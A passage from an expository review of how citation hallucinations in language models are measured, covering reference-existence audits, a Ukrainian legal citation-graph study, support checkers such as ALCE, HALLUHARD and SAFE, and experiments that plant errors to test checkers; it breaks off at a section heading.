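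The first search, in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, left 4.9% of references unmatched. Zhao and colleagues then used a language model to remove news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, which cut this to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. So more than two thirds of the apparent failures came from non-academic sources and title extraction errors. The last step, after these corrections, was to search a second index, Google Scholar.

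Some references remained unmatched even in papers written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat this share as the error of their method and subtract it. In slightly simplified form, they fit the equation

$$U_{ivt} = \alpha + \epsilon_t + \gamma_v + \eta_{ivt}$$

where $U_{ivt}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to a work in journal or venue $v$, has no match and the citing paper dates from month $t$. The term $\gamma_v$ allows for venues that are always hard to match, and $\eta_{ivt}$ is random variation. The term of interest is $\epsilon_t$, the rise in the unmatched share since November 2022. Multiplying it by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of invented ones. If the share rose from 0.3% to 0.7% in an archive with a million references a month, about 4,000 of that month's references would be inventions.

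By August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025, and think the true number is very likely higher.

The match rules that Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* can count an invented reference as real. They accept a title that differs from a real one by up to three single-character edits, so a title about a trial in women would match an otherwise identical title about men. They also accept a short title that forms the start or end of a longer one. Another rule accepts a work that Google Scholar lists only because it appears in other papers' references, provided at least three papers cite it, so an invented reference copied into three papers would pass. Zhao and colleagues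 found that entries of this sort with no publication behind them have multiplied since 2024, so Google Scholar is becoming a less reliable test of whether a source exists.

The estimate could also be too high for other reasons. The counts stop in August, and the figure for the rest of the year comes from extending an exponential curve. The subtraction also depends on the indexes missing the same share of references in 2025 as in 2022. Papers often cite recent work, which indexes take time to add, so the unmatched share could rise a little at the end of the period even if no references were invented.

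Zhao and colleagues' manual check makes a large error of this kind unlikely. Student reviewers searched for 100 unmatched references per archive from the third quarter of 2025, and the share they judged nonexistent broadly agreed with the estimates. Zhao and colleagues also tried looser match rules and found much the same rise. "At least 146,932" is probably right, but the method can't support such an exact figure. Nobody has checked the last four months.

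In an audit with a different design, Maxim Topaz and colleagues examined 97.1 million PubMed Central references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases. The team found 4,046 fabricated references, or about 0.004%, far below Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for the same library.

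The gap is partly due to timing, because Topaz and colleagues' total goes back to January 2023, when invented references were rarer. But their method also skips every invented reference that has no identifier, which may well be most of them. Both audits found that invented references are increasing. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

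### The same answers against two snapshots

Subtracting a baseline works for a trend over time, but someone testing a new model has no earlier period to subtract. A 2026 study of Ukrainian law measured how much an incomplete index can affect such a test. Its author, who works at a legal-AI company, put 100 legal questions to four commercial models and extracted the articles of law cited in the 400 answers.

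The index was a citation graph, a database of which articles Ukrainian court decisions have cited. The author had two snapshots of it, made ten weeks apart. The earlier, sparse one had about 470,000 citation records, and the later, dense one had more than 300 million. The answers, the extraction program and the scoring were the same for both.

For an answer $r$ that cites a set of articles $C_r$, and a graph that contains the set of articles $V$, the citation-grounding score is

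$$\text{CG}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|C_r \cap V|}{|C_r|} & \text{if } r \text{ cites anything} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } r \text{ cites nothing} \end{cases}$$

A model's score is the average over its answers. By this definition, a model that never cited any law would score a perfect 1.

| Model | Score, sparse graph | Score, dense graph | Citations missing from sparse graph | Citations missing from dense graph |
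|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 129 of 483 | 1 of 483 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 90 of 424 | 1 of 424 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 87 of 386 | 1 of 386 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 80 of 361 | 1 of 361 |

The models' hallucination rates, counting a missing article as a hallucination, fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% even though their answers did not change. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from first place to third, and Nova Pro rose from third to first.

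The sparse graph also made models seem to do well on criminal law and badly on family and labour law, because it held few citations of the family and labour codes. The pattern was plausible, but it vanished with the dense graph, where nearly every score was 1.00. In one answer about customs offences, a model correctly cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, but the answer scored zero because the sparse graph had none of them.

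### Why rarely cited laws go missing

A graph built from court decisions includes an article only if the author has collected at least one decision that cites it. Suppose the full graph has $k$ records that cite an article and each has a chance $p$ of being in the smaller graph. The chance that all $k$ are absent is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that the article appears is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The sparse graph had about 0.16% as many records as the dense one, which gives $p \approx 0.0016$. An article's chance of appearing is then 1.6% if it has 10 citations, about 15% if it has 100, and about 80% if it has 1,000. A lookup in the sparse graph therefore tests whether an article is famous more than whether it exists. Scoring models this way would reward citing only the best-known laws and penalize finding the precise but obscure provision.

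The author tested this explanation by drawing random samples from the dense graph and scoring the same answers against them. A sample the size of the sparse graph gave scores within 0.018 of the original ones on average. Bringing every model within 0.05 of its full score took about 9.6 million records, twenty times as many as the sparse graph had, and bringing every model within 0.02 took about 54 million.

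The formula assumes that each record enters the smaller graph independently. In practice, one decision cites several articles at once, and a program may collect decisions court by court or year by year, so the exact thresholds would differ elsewhere. Still, the close match with the original scores strongly suggests that coverage caused most of the change.

### Which flags were right

Two indexes that disagree could both be wrong, so the author checked citations against a separate register of the laws' own texts. The check included 54 different articles that the sparse graph had flagged, and all 54 were real. These came from a fifth system, described below, not from the four models in the table. The evidence for those four models is less direct. Of their 386 citations missing from the sparse graph, 382 were in the dense one.

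The author checked the remaining four individually. Two were fabricated. One model cited article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at article 193, and another cited article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at article 1308. Article 210 of the Labour Code is real, but no decision in the graph cites it. The last, article 261 of the Labour Code, is within the code's range but missing from every version in the register. It may have been repealed, but the author could not confirm this.

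An earlier version of the study reported the sparse results as hallucination rates. It included the check of the 54 articles, but the author took the result to mean that the method was cautious, flagging too much and missing nothing. That was a mistake, because flags that are always wrong carry no information about fabrication. Changing the index while keeping the answers fixed would have exposed the problem.

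### Ranking models by existence checks

The change in ranking is less meaningful than it looks because neither ranking was reliable. The author repeatedly resampled the 100 questions to see how much the scores depended on which questions were in the set, and found that no pair of models was clearly different at any graph size.

In the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average score on the sparse graph even though it had the largest share of missing citations, 27% compared with 21% to 23% for the other models. Its missing citations were presumably concentrated in answers with many citations, where each one lowers the score less. On the dense graph, every model had one missing citation, so the differences between their scores come mostly from how many other citations were in the same answer.

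From this the author concludes that no level of index coverage gives a check that is both valid and useful for comparing models, because differences between models reflect gaps in the index when it is sparse and disappear when it is dense. This seems right for these models and questions, where invented articles were very rare, but it doesn't hold for existence checks in general. Xu and colleagues' flags were 98% correct, and their models' rates ranged from 14% to 95%. An existence check can rank models well when they invent many sources and the index is good. When models rarely invent sources, testers need either far more citations or a different test, such as whether a real source supports the claim.

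The fifth system, LEX Chat, raises a separate problem. Before answering, it searches the same collection of Ukrainian court decisions that the author used to build the citation graph. It had the best score on the sparse graph, 0.873, and in the earlier version of the study the author took this as evidence that searching makes citations more reliable.

LEX Chat tends to cite articles in its own collection, and those are the articles most likely to be in the graph. Another model that cites a real article from outside the collection loses a point. An error in the collection could also help LEX Chat, since a misprinted article number might appear both in its answer and in the graph. LEX Chat scored a perfect 1.000 on the dense graph, only 0.001 above Nova Pro, and cited nothing in 21 of its 100 answers. A fair comparison would need an index from an independent source. The same concern applies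 whenever a tester checks a search-based product against the documents it searches.

The study has clear weaknesses. One person carried it out, using 100 questions about one country's law. Ukrainian law consists mainly of numbered codes, and the author expects gaps in the index to matter more in countries where lawyers cite past cases, but has not tested this. The extraction program recognised only 16 codes and the Constitution, so a model could invent an entire law without penalty. The dense graph also contains some nonsense entries, which may have let a few more fabrications pass.

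A routine update overwrote the sparse snapshot, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison. The only substitute is the author's sampling from the dense graph. Still, the drop from 15–21% to about 1% or less is far larger than any of these problems could plausibly explain, and the revision overturned the author's own published finding. The author now recommends publishing an index's size and collection date with every score, and not comparing scores from different snapshots.

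## Checking that the source supports the claim

The result of a support check depends heavily on what the tester counts as one claim and how strictly the checker reads the cited source.

### Splitting the answer

The simplest way to divide an answer into claims is to treat each sentence as one claim. Gao and colleagues do this in ALCE, except that when the answer is a list, they treat each item as a claim. With this method, one unsupported fact makes the whole sentence count as unsupported, so most newer tests have a language model break the answer into smaller statements, such as Min and colleagues' atomic facts.

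The splitter then has to match each citation to its statement. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which one citation is attached only to the word "tallest". The full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, and a checker given only that word could not verify it.

In another of their examples, a user asks how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers "three months" and cites documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but not for the three months. A checker who averaged scores across the citations could rate this answer highly, even though the one fact the user wanted has no citation.

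### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues measure citation recall, the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute support.

Let $C_i$ be the set of passages cited for statement $s_i$, and let $\phi(C, s)$ be 1 if the passages in $C$, read together, fully support $s$, and 0 otherwise. For an answer with $n$ statements,

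$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(C_i, s_i)$$

A statement without a citation scores 0. For precision, a citation $c$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations support it without $c$:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation counts toward precision if its statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant.

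Here is an invented four-sentence answer about dorvanil:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| In adults under 50 kg the daily dose should not usually exceed 3 g. | The guideline | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The kidneys clear dorvanil, and doctors should halve the dose in kidney disease. | A textbook that covers only the clearance, and the guideline, which covers only the dose | Yes | 2 of 2 |
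| Nausea is the most common side effect. | The patient leaflet, which lists side effects by frequency, and a trial that did not record them | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Dorvanil is safe in pregnancy. | A trial that excluded pregnant women | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Both citations in the kidney sentence count, because removing either one would leave half of the sentence unsupported.

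Suppose the model had also cited a drug handbook that contains both facts about the kidneys. The answer would be better sourced, but its precision would fall to 3 out of 7, or 43%, because the handbook supports the whole sentence by itself and the rule therefore counts the textbook and the guideline as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't credit partial support. Their human evaluation did count a citation that supported only part of a sentence, as long as the sentence was fully supported. By that standard, the answer would score 5 out of 7, or 71%.

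The size of the claims also affects the scores, even when the answer is the same. If a checker splits the original kidney sentence into two claims, recall rises from 75% to 80%. But if both claims keep both citations, precision falls from 67% to 50%, because each claim now has a citation that doesn't support it.

To compute $\phi$ automatically, Gao and colleagues used TRUE, a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Measured against human annotators, its accuracy was 85.1% for recall and 77.6% for precision. Even so, average citation recall for ChatGPT's answers to ambiguous factual questions was 74.7% when judged by the annotators and 75.3% when judged by TRUE, presumably because TRUE's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections mostly cancelled out.

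The checker's errors stop cancelling out when a developer uses it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to TRUE. On the ambiguous questions, recall rose by 8.6 points as measured by TRUE but only 4.6 as measured by the annotators. On explanatory questions from a Reddit forum, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points respectively. The selection improved the answers, but it probably also favoured some that TRUE had passed by mistake.

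A system could also get nearly perfect recall and precision by copying out the top search result and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore measure fluency and correctness as well. The full passage scores poorly on fluency because it is unnaturally long for an answer, and its first two sentences alone score poorly on correctness because they leave out too much of the expected content.

### How HALLUHARD works

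ALCE's passages are 100 words long, so a checker can read each one in full. Citations in ordinary use lead to whole court judgments, guidelines and papers. *HALLUHARD*, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests such citations in six steps.

1. Write the opening questions. There are 950 of them: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers. Half of these papers had between 5 and 30 citations and half had more than 1,000.

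2. Hold a conversation. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. In the three subjects other than coding, every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

3. Extract the claims. A language model copies out each claim together with its citation. The testers then take five claims at random from each answer.

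4. Search for evidence. For each claim, a language model writes a query and receives a handful of Google results. It then decides whether it needs another search, up to a limit of five.

5. Read the sources. The program downloads full web pages and PDFs and selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.

6. Give a verdict. GPT-5-mini decides whether the citation correctly identifies a real source and whether that source fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim is a hallucination. When GPT-5-mini can't decide, the program passes the claim to a model that can search the web itself.

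Code rarely comes with citations, so for coding questions GPT-5-mini checks the whole reply for packages, installation commands and functions that do not exist.

HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* includes an example of a support failure. A model states that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cites the paper that introduced the benchmark. But Wei and colleagues wanted questions whose answers would not change over time, so the paper does not support the claim.

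To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited subjects, along with all 200 coding questions. Each conversation has three answers with five claims per answer, so there are at most 1,500 claims per cited subject for each model.

Checking a fixed number of claims is meant to stop a model from improving its score by writing less. I doubt this fully works, because a model that makes only five safe claims is scored on those five, while if it adds 20 riskier ones, most of the sample will come from the riskier ones.

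The extractor in *HALLUHARD* also skips expressions of uncertainty and claims without citations. A model that left the citation off a doubtful claim would lose recall in ALCE, but in *HALLUHARD* the claim would not count. The instruction to cite everything makes such omissions less likely, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. These are their hallucination rates:

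| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest in the test. Nearly all of the drop came from research and medicine. With search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law.

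These models date from late 2025, and newer ones will probably do better. GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than GPT-5 in all four subjects, averaging 58.8% compared with 71.8% when neither model used extended reasoning.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed. Under their published rules, a claim whose reference fails also automatically fails the support check, so the support failures include invented and misidentified references. The last column below excludes these to show how often a correctly identified source failed to support the claim.

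| Model | Reference failed | Support failed | Support failed when the reference was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 48% |

Without search, both models often cited real papers but got their contents wrong. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because titles appear widely online, while details usually appear only in the full text.

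Search helped Opus 4.5 match its claims to its sources, but it barely helped GPT-5.2-thinking do so. With search, the share of claims whose reference was sound but did not support them fell from 45.3% to 22.5% for Opus 4.5, and only from 45.7% to 45.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Almost all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement came from citing sources correctly.

Opus 4.5 may have achieved this partly by choosing easier sources. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The hallucination rate doesn't show which kind of source a model used, and a low rate is less useful to a researcher if the model got it by citing encyclopedias.

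In the three cited subjects, models also hallucinated more in later answers. They received the whole conversation each time, including their own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers to the research questions and repeated 34 of them later. A test made up only of single questions will miss these errors.

### Comparing the checker with SAFE and with people

Most earlier tests of long answers used SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a checker released with the LongFact prompts. SAFE also splits an answer into separate facts and has a language model search for each one, but it uses only Google's search snippets, not the full pages. It checks each fact against whatever the search returns, whether or not the answer cited those sources, so it is more a check on truth than on citations.

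Snippets can be too short to settle a technical claim. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited a physics review for the claim that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE found only general descriptions of the review and rejected the claim, while the *HALLUHARD* checker found the relevant discussion in the full text. A vaguely worded snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

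To compare the checkers, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates read ten answers to research questions and judge about 120 claims, which took around ten hours. The researchers also tested an OpenAI model with its own web search.

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on support |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HALLUHARD* checker with the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
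| OpenAI model with the people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The *HALLUHARD* checker beats SAFE on support by six points, or about seven claims. Fan and colleagues attribute half of the cases that only their checker got right to text that SAFE had not seen, and the rest to differences in strictness. Reading the full text plausibly helps, but this comparison is only weak evidence of how much.

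The 87.9% agreement is also uncertain. If the 120 claims were independent, the true agreement could be anywhere from 82% to 94%, and the range is probably wider because claims from the same answer aren't independent. A separate check on legal questions gave a similar result. A human annotator reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 94% of them on the reference and 86% on support. These rates may be slightly high, because the annotator was reviewing the checker's verdicts instead of judging the claims without seeing them.

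Many of the disagreements were about how closely the source had to match the claim, and the two postgraduates also disagreed about this. One wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. In one case, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should guide struggling students with questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The checker rejected the claim because the sample questions were not in the book, but the people accepted it as a fair application of the book's ideas.

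At other times the checker was too lenient. It accepted a model's account of a trademark ruling about the name "Fish-Fri", but the annotator objected that the model had turned the decision into a general rule about puns that the court never stated. Distortions that checkers accept are a larger problem than this one case suggests.

The reference check can be too strict. The checker rejected one citation for giving a paper's last page as 644 instead of 645. Under the rules, the claim then also failed the support check, whatever the paper contained. But the rules treat a "page not found" error as a technical problem rather than a hallucination, so an invented web address might not be counted as one.

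### Grading correctness and support separately

*HALLUHARD* does not detect a false claim when the cited source supports it. This gap is serious for legal claims, because an old judgment may fully support a statement that a later court has overturned.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 legal queries and preregistered them, putting the set on record before running the test. They gave the queries to three commercial legal research tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4. They reviewed the answers by hand for accuracy and for whether the cited authorities supported them.

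An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a proposition. Under this definition, a correct statement of the law that cites an irrelevant case is a hallucination. So is an accurate summary of an overturned judgment, if the answer presents it as current law.

Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The remaining 58% of its responses include refusals to answer, which don't count as accurate but contain no false claims.

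Fan and colleagues took about 200 of their 250 legal questions from this set, but the two tests' results aren't comparable. Magesh and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, so one bad claim made the entire answer a hallucination, while Fan and colleagues judged each claim separately.

Separate grades are more useful than a combined one because readers can combine them to suit their own needs. A lawyer who checks every citation anyway may care mostly about how often the tool cites the wrong case. Someone without access to the cases will care more about whether the answer is right.

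### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for a document that matches each statement, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. Others give the model the documents first and have it write the citations as part of the answer. These citations may or may not reflect what the model used.

Wallat and colleagues tested a model of the second type, Cohere's Command R+. They gave it real users' questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They then took a short phrase from an answer for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, where it provided no information. They asked the question again with the altered document among the passages and recorded whether the model now cited that document for the same phrase.

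The model cited 12% of the altered documents that were random, 57% of those it had considered relevant but had not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else. The 57% that Wallat and colleagues highlight is therefore the highest of the three rates in an artificial test, and it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The experiment shows that Command R+ often attaches citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues also take it as evidence that the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that supports the answer. They may be right, but the model could instead have taken the answer from the original passage and then cited the altered document because it contained the same words. They acknowledge that a firm conclusion would require looking at the model's internal states. They tested only one model, from 2024.

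For a rate that counts only unsupported claims, none of this matters, because a supported claim passes however the model arrived at it.

When a system adds its citations afterwards and searches badly, true statements count as hallucinations. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT's answers from memory covered 18.6% of the expected points, compared with 12.0% when Gao and colleagues gave it passages to read. But the passages the software attached to the answers from memory supported only 15.5% of the statements, compared with 51.1% for the answers written with passages. A tester who counted every unsupported statement as a hallucination would report a rate of 84.5% for the answers with better coverage and 48.9% for the others. When Gao and colleagues read the answers from memory, they found many were correct but didn't resemble any passage closely enough for the software to find a match.

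Whether the model used the cited document also matters when a tester wants to know how a system will behave after its documents change. A good support score doesn't show that it did, because a model that answers from memory scores well as long as its memory and the documents agree. Wallat and colleagues propose, but did not run, a direct test in which the tester changes the relevant fact in the cited document and asks again. If the tester edits the dorvanil guideline to give a limit of 2 g, a model that still answers 3 g and cites the guideline was not using it.

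## Small errors that pass the check

Checkers catch claims unrelated to their cited source fairly easily, but they do much worse when a claim repeats most of the source and changes one condition, quantity or relation.

### Five changes to one sentence

Suppose the dorvanil guideline follows its sentence on the 3 g limit with two more: "Doses above 3 g were associated with liver injury" and "The limit does not apply in intensive care". The table shows five ways a model could distort this passage. The overlap column gives the share of each claim's words that appear in the matching guideline sentence.

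| Change | Claim in the answer | Word overlap | Does it follow from the guideline? | What a language model has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger wording | In adults under 50 kg the daily dose must never exceed 3 g. | 85% | No | "Usually" allowed exceptions |
| Lost condition | The daily dose should not usually exceed 3 g. | 100% | No | The claim now covers heavier adults |
| Changed unit | In adults under 50 kg each dose should not usually exceed 3 g. | 92% | Yes | Three such doses a day come to 9 g |
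| Association turned into cause | Doses above 3 g caused liver injury. | 86% | No | Something else may explain the injuries |
| Lost exception | In adults under 50 kg the daily dose should not usually exceed 3 g. | 100% | Yes, from that sentence alone | Another sentence exempts intensive care |

Word overlap does not catch these errors. An accurate paraphrase, "Adults lighter than 50 kg should normally take no more than 3 g a day", scores 40%, far below all five distortions.

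An entailment checker, which decides whether one text follows from another, should reject the stronger wording, the lost condition and the causal claim. It would be right to accept the changed unit, because if the day's total stays within 3 g, no single dose can exceed 3 g. Yet this error is the most dangerous of the five, because a patient could read it as permission to take 3 g several times a day.

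A language model has enough medical knowledge to catch all of these, but it can also detect a difference and dismiss it as harmless. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a citation that had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". The model checking it detected the change, labelled it a minor typo and passed the citation.

A checker can't catch the lost exception if it receives only the sentence about the limit. This matters for long documents, where a program first selects the passages the checker will read. Zhang, Belcak and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested four steps of hallucination detection separately on 12,000 cases and found that models did worst at finding the evidence.

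The claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" is a real error of this kind. The SimpleQA paper discusses answers that change over time only to rule them out, so a checker that looked only for the right paper and subject would pass the claim. Fan and colleagues' checker caught the error by comparing the claim with the paper's statements about such answers.

### Errors between the claims

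Splitting an answer into claims makes small factual changes easier to find, but it also discards the connections between the claims, so an answer can be misleading even when every claim passes.

Omissions are the simplest case. To catch an answer that gives the dorvanil limit but leaves out the liver warning, a tester needs a separate list of what a good answer should include.

Combining two sources can also create an error that neither contains. Suppose one paper reports that dorvanil raises the level of a second drug in the blood, and another reports that very high levels of that drug cause bleeding. A model writes that dorvanil causes bleeding and cites both, but neither paper shows that dorvanil raises the level that far. If the splitter reduces the answer to the two papers' findings, both claims pass and the unsupported conclusion is never checked. Testers can plant this sort of error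 deliberately. *PrefixNLI* (2025) includes a prompt for making a model combine several facts into a single inaccurate generalization.

The order of true statements can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who leaves her violent partner, Mike, and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

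The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the last. At the easiest of the four difficulty levels, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and at the hardest, 5% to 15% were.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker gave a correct summary a higher score than a shuffled one, so guessing scores 50%. Min and colleagues' method of checking atomic facts one by one scored 50.5%, and methods that check sentence by sentence scored 52% to 57%. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. The atomic-fact method used the same model, so splitting the text lowered the score by about 14 points.

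These are small models from 2024 and 2025. A current model reading the whole text would probably do better, but it would help much less with claim-by-claim checking, because the order is already lost when the checker receives the claims.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

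Here $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is the share of pairs of supported events that are in the right order. Suppose an answer has eight events and two descriptions, all supported by the source, but puts half of the event pairs in the wrong order. A claim-by-claim check gives it 100%, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60%.

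DoveScore reached 65.3% on MontageLie, far better than the atomic-fact method but only a point better than having the same model read everything at once. The benchmark also contains only stories, where the order of events matters a great deal. Order probably matters less in an answer about drug doses, though a legal answer that reverses two rulings could be badly wrong.

Splitting answers into claims does help catch changed details. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 questions with reference answers and produced five versions of each answer, from an accurate paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. In an answer about American independence, the mildest change moved 4 July 1776 to 5 August, and the most severe version had the colonies leaving Spanish rule. They then measured how well each checker's scores ranked the versions, with 1 for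 a perfect ranking. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.86 when it judged whole answers, and 0.94 when it only split the answers into claims and a small entailment model compared them with the reference. The experiments date from 2025 and used older models, but together with MontageLie they suggest checking both the whole answer and its separate claims, since each check finds errors that the other tends to miss.

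### Planting errors to test a checker

To find out what a checker misses, a tester can plant errors in answers known to be correct. The tester makes one change to each answer, such as removing a condition, and has people confirm that the result is now wrong. The checker then judges the original and altered answers. The detection rate is the share of altered answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of originals it flags. Testers should calculate the detection rate separately for each kind of error, because a checker can have a high overall rate and still miss every removed condition.

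A checker's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. In Xu and colleagues' test of models as judges of references, ERNIE caught all 50 invalid references but also flagged 88% of the valid ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that verify references, found false-alarm rates from 2.9% to 86.0% across language models. It included only 12 real papers listed with the wrong authors, and no stand-alone checker with a usable false-alarm rate caught more than a quarter of them.

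A tester can also leave the answer alone and change the source. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a language model picks one value that the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. For dorvanil, the tester would change 3 g to 2 g throughout the guideline and keep the answer at 3 g. This preserves the answer's natural wording, but if one passage still gives 3 g, the checker may be right to accept the answer.

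Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted errors in real legal citations, about 2,000 from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Easy errors replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. Hard errors kept the case and changed only the page number, so the checker received a page on a related subject that did not support the claim. The table shows results on court opinions for five of the 14 model configurations. The last two columns come from a stricter prompt, with instructions to check quotations and not to accept a page just because its topic matched.

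| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms | Wrong page caught, strict prompt | False alarms, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
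| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

A test that planted only wrong cases would make all of these checkers look nearly perfect. Models did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages with the ordinary prompt, possibly because briefs make narrower claims.

In one error that GPT-5 missed, the citation quoted a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page GPT-5 received was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified this with a sentence that was not on the page. It invented justifications like this for about two thirds of the errors it missed, so a checker's explanation is not good evidence that it read the source correctly.

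When a missed citation contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors, but it would also have flagged otherwise accurate quotations with small changes in punctuation or spelling.

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models flag more pages without making them better at telling wrong pages from correct ones. This conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate rose more than its detection rate. It seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection rate rose by 15 percentage points and false alarm rate by only one.

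Some of the planted errors may not have been errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts who checked 23 citations from each collection agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. Mislabelled citations could therefore explain some of the misses, but probably not most of them.

Checkers do much better when they have a list of errors to look for. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) had 29 models write biographies of him and listed the false statements he found. With this list, Gemini 3 Pro identified 88% of the listed errors that appeared in the biographies, and 99% of its matches were right. This makes it easy to check new answers for known mistakes, but the method cannot find a false statement that is not on the list.

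### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

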